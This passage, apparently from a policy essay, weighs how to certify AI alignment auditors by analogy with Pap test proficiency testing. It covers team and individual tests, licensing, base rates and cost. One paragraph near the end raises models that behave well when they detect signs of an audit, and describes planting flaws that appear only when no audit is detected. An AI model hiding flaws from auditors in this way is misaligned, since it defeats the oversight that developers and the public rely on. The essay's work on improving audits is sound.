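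It therefore makes sense to issue certificates for particular kinds of models, flaws and tools, and to update them every year by testing the auditor on a few new cases. The examiners could pool each auditor's results over several years but give recent ones more weight. An early draft of SB 813 would have let the state designate verification organizations for three years at a time. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee recommended the same interval for Pap test readers, whose work changes far more slowly.

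The rules should be easier to revise than the Pap test rules have been. SB 813 is better in this respect because it requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology changes. A law could reasonably require auditors to be tested on known cases, but it should leave the number and type of cases to guidance.

### Individuals or teams

Current rules apply mainly to the team or the firm, and there is a good argument for this. A serious audit may need one person who can interpret a model's internal activity, another who can write convincing scenarios and a third who understands the company's computer systems. Useful specialists would fail if each were tested alone on the whole job. Only a team test would show whether they share findings and settle disagreements well.

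A team's result is a poor measure of its weakest member. Suppose three auditors work independently and each finds 60% of flaws. Together they find about 94%. If a fourth auditor who never finds anything joins them, the team still scores 94%. That would be harmless if all four always examined everything, but a team is likely to divide thousands of transcripts among its members, and then nobody effective reads the fourth auditor's share.

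Cytology practice suggests testing people individually when their judgment can close a case, as a cytotechnologist's negative reading usually does. In an alignment audit, that would mean testing someone who can dismiss a suspicious transcript without a second reader, or a lead auditor who decides that no further investigation is necessary. Illinois already requires the lead auditor's signature, so the lead auditor is an obvious candidate for an individual test. Specialists have less need for one if colleagues always review their findings.

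Firms should take a team test as well. A firm could, for example, audit a few planted models each year with its usual staff and methods, while the people with authority to close cases also take the shorter transcript test.

### A license, or something less

How much evidence a test needs depends on what people do with the result. A license needs the most, because a low score stops someone from working. A licensing authority would have to show that scores predict the quality of real audits. No one has convincingly shown that cytology test scores predict the quality of real cytology work, since the one direct study found a correlation of only 0.24.

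A license could also do harm while so few people can do this work. If most candidates who fail are competent but unlucky, some good auditors will leave, as some Pap test readers apparently did after failing once. A license could also make audits look more reliable than they are. California seems to have recognized the danger of relying too much on an audit. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a defense against lawsuits if an approved organization had certified their model. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

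An entry examination, like the long test Nagy proposed for new Pap test readers, would be easier to justify. A firm could use the transcript test to decide when a new auditor may dismiss evidence without a second reader. An auditor with a low score would get more supervision instead of being fired, so a mistake in the test would do much less harm.

Training doesn't require a pass mark. Auditors could investigate models too difficult for an examination, then learn what they missed and see the evidence. As with CAP's education proposal, someone would still have to decide what to do about auditors who kept doing badly.

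Research should probably come before certification. Several auditors could read the same transcripts independently, and researchers could measure how often they agree and whether some are consistently better than others. Individual certificates would add almost nothing if the auditors differ little. If they differ a lot, firms would know that the choice of auditor matters, and the transcripts that separated good auditors from weak ones could become the basis of an examination.

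Professional bodies may want to run such a test. BABL AI, an audit company that supported California's registry, says its chief executive helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. An association of this kind would have the expertise but also mixed interests, as CAP did. An examiner should at least publish how many people fail, how many never return and which cases they missed.

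### Where the comparison with cytology fails

A later biopsy can check the reading of a Pap slide from ordinary work, at least when a lesion is present. No equivalent test exists for an AI model. If an auditor clears a real model, a second team can repeat the investigation, but both teams may miss the same flaw. Even an incident after release may be ambiguous, since bad instructions can produce the same behavior as a hidden objective. It would therefore be much harder to learn whether examination scores predict good work for auditors than it was for Pap test readers, whose slides researchers rescreened.

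How far a certified auditor's conclusion can be trusted depends partly on how common serious hidden flaws are, which nobody knows. If an auditor detects 90% of flaws and wrongly accuses 10% of clean models, 90% of the auditor's accusations will be right in an examination where half the models are flawed. If only one real model in 50 has a serious flaw, about 16% will be right. Cytologists can do this calculation because they know that roughly 5% of their slides are abnormal, but alignment auditors have no such figure for real models.

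Unlike cells on a slide, a model may also behave well because it detects signs of an audit. The testers could train a model to show a flaw only when it detects no such signs. That would show whether an auditor can catch that planted flaw, but a future model might recognize audits from different clues, and the auditor could miss its flaws.

The numbers of people and cases also differ. More than 12,000 people took the first national Pap proficiency test, enough to find bad slides and compare professions. If a study like the one in cytology had only 50 auditors, a correlation of 0.24 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Researchers could also easily miss a real correlation.

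But the small number of major AI models also means that two separate teams could audit every major release. Laboratories can't afford to have two people read every Pap slide in full, so a great deal depends on each reader. A missed flaw in a major AI model could also do much more damage than a missed abnormality on a slide. If each team finds 70% of serious flaws and their misses are independent, together they will find 91%. The real gain would be smaller, because teams with the same tools tend to miss the same things.

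The time required is a serious argument against an elaborate individual examination. At 32 hours a model, a test with 29 flawed and 29 clean models would take an auditor as long as 58 real investigations of the same length. Most of that time would be better spent on second audits. A ten-hour transcript test would avoid this problem and help firms decide whom to put on each team.
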